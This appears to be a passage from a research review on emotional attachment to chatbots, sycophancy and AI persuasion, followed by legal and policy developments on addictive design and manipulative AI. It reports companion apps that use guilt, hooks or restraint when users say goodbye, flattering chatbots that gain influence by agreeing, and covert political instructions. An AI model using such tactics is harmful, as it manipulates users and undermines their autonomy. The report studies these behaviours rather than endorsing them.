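The friendly versions became less engaging over the month, while the cold ones became more engaging. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, and somewhat faster with the friendly versions. This resembles the split between wanting and liking that researchers have proposed for phones, but this study measured both repeatedly in the same people.

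The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may be an ordinary reaction to an ending. When the study ended, 44% of people accepted an offer to say goodbye, but overall, those with friendly versions were no more likely to accept than those with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time but liked it less. This is not a clinical diagnosis. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each of these two ratings rose or fell, so random fluctuation alone could put many people in any one group. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. The friendly versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters.

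The chatbot's friendliness made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. The personal conversations probably did little harm, because people who had them ended up about as well as a separate sample who had talked to the chatbot only once.

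Attachment was strongest at a friendliness setting of 0.5, halfway between the model's normal behaviour and the friendliest version, which put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a steady trend towards friendliness, with the median 2025 model at about 0.28. Commercial chatbots were therefore moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

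### Heavy use, voices and memory

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people having a lonely month may have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely on average.

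The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and also assigned the type of topic. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale than those who typed. But people used the expressive voice for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). If longer use makes people more dependent, the equal-time comparison leaves out that part of the voice's effect.

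A chatbot's memory of its user seems to have little effect on attachment. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile from a long survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the chatbot with each session, but personalisation made no detectable difference. Memory also had mostly no effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend.

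After the first session, people using either personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to follow its advice. The version with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on, so the cause was probably its instructions to personalise. The gap had narrowed by the fifth day.

In a final task, people who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Five days is also too short to show how people respond to an assistant that has stored information about them for a year.

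### When users say goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop people from ending a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, collecting 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure or a hook, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

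The researchers suspect a commercial motive, because these apps earn more when people stay. But several offer huge numbers of fictional characters, and a language model playing a jealous lover may produce clingy lines without being instructed to retain users. The results from Flourish at least show that a companion app can let users leave without such lines.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 Americans chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

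| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: it demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Guilt: it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

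Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or irritation rather than enjoyment, and many were being polite. Of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

The hook worked best, partly because the only way to hear the "one more thing" is to reply, but it added less than a minute and a half. In another experiment, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. Such tactics can reach only people who say they are leaving. In the chatbot records the researchers examined, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a goodbye.

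### Does attachment make a chatbot more persuasive?

People often take advice from friends that they would ignore from a stranger, so attachment to a chatbot might plausibly make it more persuasive. The closest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none.

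People with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, on a seven-point scale. They also intended more strongly to act on what it told them. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they saw them just as much.

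This is evidence of influence, but the chatbot gained it by agreeing with people. Persuading people often requires disagreeing with them, and a flattering chatbot that starts to argue loses what made it attractive. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot could persuade people who had come to rely on it to accept a conclusion they disliked.

A friendly manner doesn't reliably make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people heard an AI assistant argue against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. Making the assistant warmer reduced its persuasiveness, and so did tailoring it to the person's context, but the two together did better than their separate effects would predict. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither change worked by increasing trust. The experiment didn't test attachment, which may take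 weeks to develop. The covert chatbot in the eight-week field experiment barely persuaded people even after a month of contact, but its arguments were very brief.

The claim that attachment to a chatbot makes each of its arguments more convincing is plausible but unproven, because nobody seems to have tested it directly. Researchers could do so by combining two existing designs. They could assign people to a friendly or a formal chatbot for a month, then have both chatbots make the same case against something the participants believe. Comparing these participants with newcomers who heard the same case would show how much a month's acquaintance adds to the persuasive effect.

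Attachment could still increase a chatbot's influence by leading people to use it more. Someone who discusses every difficult decision with a chatbot gives it many chances to influence them, even if each of its arguments is no more convincing than a stranger's.

### Useful or hard to leave

People also return to useful things. OpenAI argues that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and since August 2025 ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions. Someone who opens it every morning to fix a spreadsheet may have no attachment to it. The trials partly support this view. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions were no more helpful than the cold ones and lost much of their early advantage, so a company that looks beyond first impressions has less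 reason to make its chatbot friendly.

Strong attachment also appears to be rare. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. That is still about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

Companies can lose users who feel manipulated. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, guilt-tripping and restraining replies made people much more inclined to quit. Users in the eight-week field experiment became slightly less willing to keep a chatbot that quietly argued with them, and complaints helped to end the GPT-4o update within days. But user backlash works mainly against tactics that people notice and dislike. The hook in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people longest without making them any more inclined to quit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all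 three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

A company can't tell from return rates whether people come back to a chatbot for help or for companionship. It could find out by giving randomly chosen users a version with a plainer manner but the same abilities for several months. If they returned as often as other users and got as much done, people had probably been coming back because the chatbot was useful. If they got as much done in fewer visits, the friendlier manner had mainly been adding visits.

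## When influence or design is wrongful

Advertisements, sermons and news programmes all try to influence people or hold their attention, so a law against influence in general would ban many ordinary activities. Courts, legislators and AI companies have to look for some further wrong, such as careless design, a false statement, a hidden technique or very large harm. Proving each of these takes different evidence, and research on feeds and chatbots provides some kinds much better than others.

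### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

In July 2023 a young woman known in court papers as K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, were also defendants but settled before the trial. She was 20 by the time of the verdict. According to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026), she told the jury that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* lists infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations among the features she blamed for her compulsive use.

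The jury answered the same seven questions about each company, set out in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and its counterpart for YouTube. The first two were whether the company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five, about warnings, began with whether the company knew or should have known that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. Jurors also decided whether it had failed to warn users adequately, whether a reasonable company would have warned them, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm.

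On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to every question for both companies. The vote was ten to two in K.G.M.'s favour each time, according to Good Morning America. The jury set her damages at $3 million, held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%, and found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026) reports additional punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Unless they win on appeal, Meta therefore owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million, a total of $6 million.

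None of the seven questions put to the jury was whether Instagram or YouTube is addictive. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that they were, but a juror who thought autoplay had mainly harmed K.G.M. by making her lose sleep could also have answered yes to all seven.

### Why the case was about design

It is hard to sue a platform in the United States over what its users post, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for other people's content and the First Amendment protects their freedom to carry lawful speech. If a girl claims that a video praising self-starvation harmed her, her claim is about content, whereas a claim that autoplay kept her awake until three in the morning is about design, because it doesn't depend on what the videos showed.

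Judge Carolyn Kuhl repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). In June she refused to set the verdict aside, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including addiction, "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). This finding means that a reasonable jury could reach the verdict, not that the judge agreed with it. Google and Meta both appealed in July (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

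Design is easiest to separate from content in notifications and autoplay. It is harder with infinite scroll, which holds few people unless the content interests them, and hardest with recommendations, because recommendation software works by choosing content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users behave. X's published formula ranks posts mainly by predicted reactions, so it looks much closer to those algorithms than to selection under content standards.

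### What one verdict can show

In her civil case, K.G.M. needed to show only that each company's negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in her harm, even if other factors contributed. Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", the Daily Herald reports, but the jury did not have to find such a link.

She also didn't have to show that the platforms harm most of their users. A builder who leaves out a handrail can be negligent even if nearly everyone climbs the stairs safely. So the verdict doesn't conflict with the survey in which only 2% of adult Instagram users had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, 2% is millions of people, and a company may be careless to ignore them. But the verdict isn't evidence that the 2% figure is too low.

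Nobody could observe how K.G.M. would have fared without Instagram and YouTube, so jurors had to judge this from testimony about her life. In this respect, their task was harder than that of an experimenter, who could estimate the average effect of autoplay but not its effect on any one person.

Her trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides judge what similar claims are worth. By June 2026, California's state courts had more than 3,300 such cases and federal courts had about 2,400, according to Sunil. The later test cases have added little information. In July a second plaintiff, known as R.K.C., dropped his claim against Meta without payment after settling with the other companies. Claims Journal's *Teen Drops Lawsuit Against Meta, Google and Snap Ahead of Trial* (2026) reports that another teenager dropped her case in August. The next trial reached jury selection before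 Meta settled on 30 October and Snap on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* and its earlier reporting.

The Los Angeles test cases had produced only one verdict by early November. Legal observers told the Daily Journal in July that the early outcomes showed more about litigation strategy than about how the remaining cases would go. Companies may settle weak claims to avoid a trial, and plaintiffs may drop strong ones because trials are exhausting.

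### New Mexico and the $17 billion settlement

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, in a case about child predators on Instagram and Facebook. People often mention the two verdicts together, but the New Mexico one is not evidence of addictive design, because a company can mislead people about the safety of a product that isn't addictive.

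A judge decided the second phase of the case without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms public health or safety. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he found Meta had contributed to the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention.

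A group of states also took Meta to federal trial, accusing it of deliberately designing addictive features and hiding the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and change its platforms for users under 18. The judge approved the settlement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The case ended without a verdict, so it did not establish whether the features are addictive.

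*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the settlement's terms. The table compares four of them with the closest experimental evidence, nearly all of it from adults.

| Term for users under 18 | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can lift | Adults offered optional limits cut their use of the six types of app by 16% |
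| No notifications from 10pm to 7am or during school hours | People who turned notifications off for a week checked their phones as often as before |
| No display of like counts | People posting memes waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes |
| Option of a non-personalised feed | Facebook and Instagram users assigned a chronological feed spent much less time there |

The daily limit looks the most promising, although teenagers who have a limit imposed on them may respond differently from adults who choose one. The notification rule may protect sleep and lessons even if it doesn't reduce checking overall. The feed option could have a large effect on teenagers who use it, but perhaps few will, since most people in the experiment on X had not chosen its chronological feed.

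Limits on some apps can push people towards others. Meta's settlement with the states partly addresses this problem, because Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta will release about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures and pay the same amount between them. This gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Common limits could also help teenagers who stay on an app mainly because their friends are there, since their friends would spend less time on it too.

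### TikTok and the laws on addictive feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators act without identifying a user who was harmed. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this rule through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and suggested phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

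The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Frequent opening may be just habit, but it is a good reason for a company to investigate, and failing to investigate can itself breach this law.

In the United States, New York and California took a simpler approach in 2024, passing laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws roughly define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks posts using data about the user. Regulators can check this without measuring anyone's symptoms, but the definition fits the evidence only loosely. It would probably cover a feed ranked by predicted satisfaction as well as one ranked by predicted clicks, since both use personal data, but it might not cover an endless chronological feed with autoplay.

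In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the Californian law stand but blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. In its settlement with the states, Meta has now agreed to ban like counts for users under 18, which California could not require by law.

Other states are considering similar rules. Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating a bill in August 2026, according to GBH (2026). The House version would ban children under 14 from social media and require parental consent at 14 and 15. Platforms could not show 14- and 15-year-olds addictive feeds, or send them notifications between midnight and 6am.

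### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and has applied since February 2025. A practice is illegal under the part that deals with manipulation in general only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work beyond a person's awareness, like an image that flashes past too quickly to notice.
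2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend the harm, which matters when a system learns manipulative tactics because they earn more clicks or better ratings. According to the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

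The table applies the conditions to a chatbot that makes claims faster than people can check them and to one with a hidden political instruction. Both applications are interpretations of the text, since neither example comes from a court case.

| Condition | Flood of unchecked claims | Hidden political instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably, if many claims are false; doubtful if they are true | Probably deceptive, if users think the chatbot is neutral |
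| Impaired decision | Plausible, because people can't check the claims in time | Plausible, because people have no reason to be on guard |
| Different decision | Likely for some people, but hard to prove for any one of them | Unlikely at the low dose tested in the eight-week experiment |
| Significant harm | Depends on the topic | Hard to show for a change of political opinion |

The last condition excludes the most cases. If a chatbot overwhelms someone with claims until they stop taking insulin, the harm is obvious, and the ban would very likely apply if the claims were false. It is hard to identify a significant harm when the same chatbot persuades someone to oppose a higher minimum wage. A voter who changes sides is not injured, and calling the result harmful would require the authorities to decide which policy is right. A regulator could argue more convincingly that the chatbot harmed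 the fairness of an election, but would probably need evidence that it had influenced many people.

The third condition is a problem for persuasion experiments because they measure the average effect well but can't identify which participants would otherwise have kept their original view. The jury in K.G.M.'s case had the opposite problem, since it decided what had happened to one person without an experiment that could show the average effect. The Act's reference to groups of people may help with the third condition, because a randomised experiment can show that a group decided differently.

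The ban is therefore poorly suited to covert political persuasion, which is wrong mostly because it is concealed. A company that repeated the eight-week experiment on millions of users would deceive them all, yet it might break this law only if the deception worked and did serious harm. EU rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsors may work better when someone has paid for the instruction.

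### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

AI companies have also set their own limits, usually for far greater harms than the AI Act covers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among four risks the company would track in its models. A model would be rated "high" if its content was about as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a country, such as a leading politician. OpenAI said it would not release a model at that level until safeguards had reduced the risk. It rated GPT-4o "medium" in 2024.

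OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in April 2025. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

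In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The definition has no numerical threshold, so two evaluators could look at the same experiment and disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

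The evidence partly supports OpenAI's decision. The persuasive effects of text conversations mostly fade within months, and no experiment has shown harm close to the scale of thousands of deaths. Usage rules can also ban a campaign that deceives voters while allowing a health service that corrects false beliefs about vaccines, whereas a limit on persuasiveness would restrict both. But the change came about a year before experiments in which AI systems, including one of OpenAI's, out-persuaded elite debaters. Under the old framework, OpenAI would have had to say whether that counted as "high". Usage rules also restrain customers more than the company, and they don't apply to someone who has trained a small open model to persuade.

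The AI Act can apply when one person is significantly harmed, whereas both companies' frameworks address harm on a vast scale. A chatbot that shifted a close election by half a point might meet neither standard.

### Free speech and hidden persuasion

American free speech law protects political argument most strongly, including the right to hear it as well as to make it. How far this protection extends to chatbots is less clear. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. A rule against persuasive political chatbots would force courts to settle the issue.

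Such a rule would also restrict good uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories or raising money for a children's charity. A chatbot's persuasiveness is therefore a poor test of whether it has wronged people.

A ban on false claims would miss arguments that mislead by arranging true statements, although it seems fairer. It would also have officials decide disputed facts during an election campaign, when they have the strongest motive to decide them in their own favour.

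Rules against concealment interfere less because they don't restrict the arguments themselves. A company could still give its chatbot a political aim but would have to tell users about it. The AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. But in experiments, warnings about persuasion have worked better than labels saying that a machine wrote the message, so disclosing the political aim would probably protect people more.

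Companies could challenge a disclosure rule too, but American courts have generally accepted requirements to state plain facts about a product more readily than limits on what people may say. A harder problem is that the company may have no instruction to disclose. A chatbot could acquire a political slant in training without anyone at the company choosing it, much as GPT-4o acquired its flattery.
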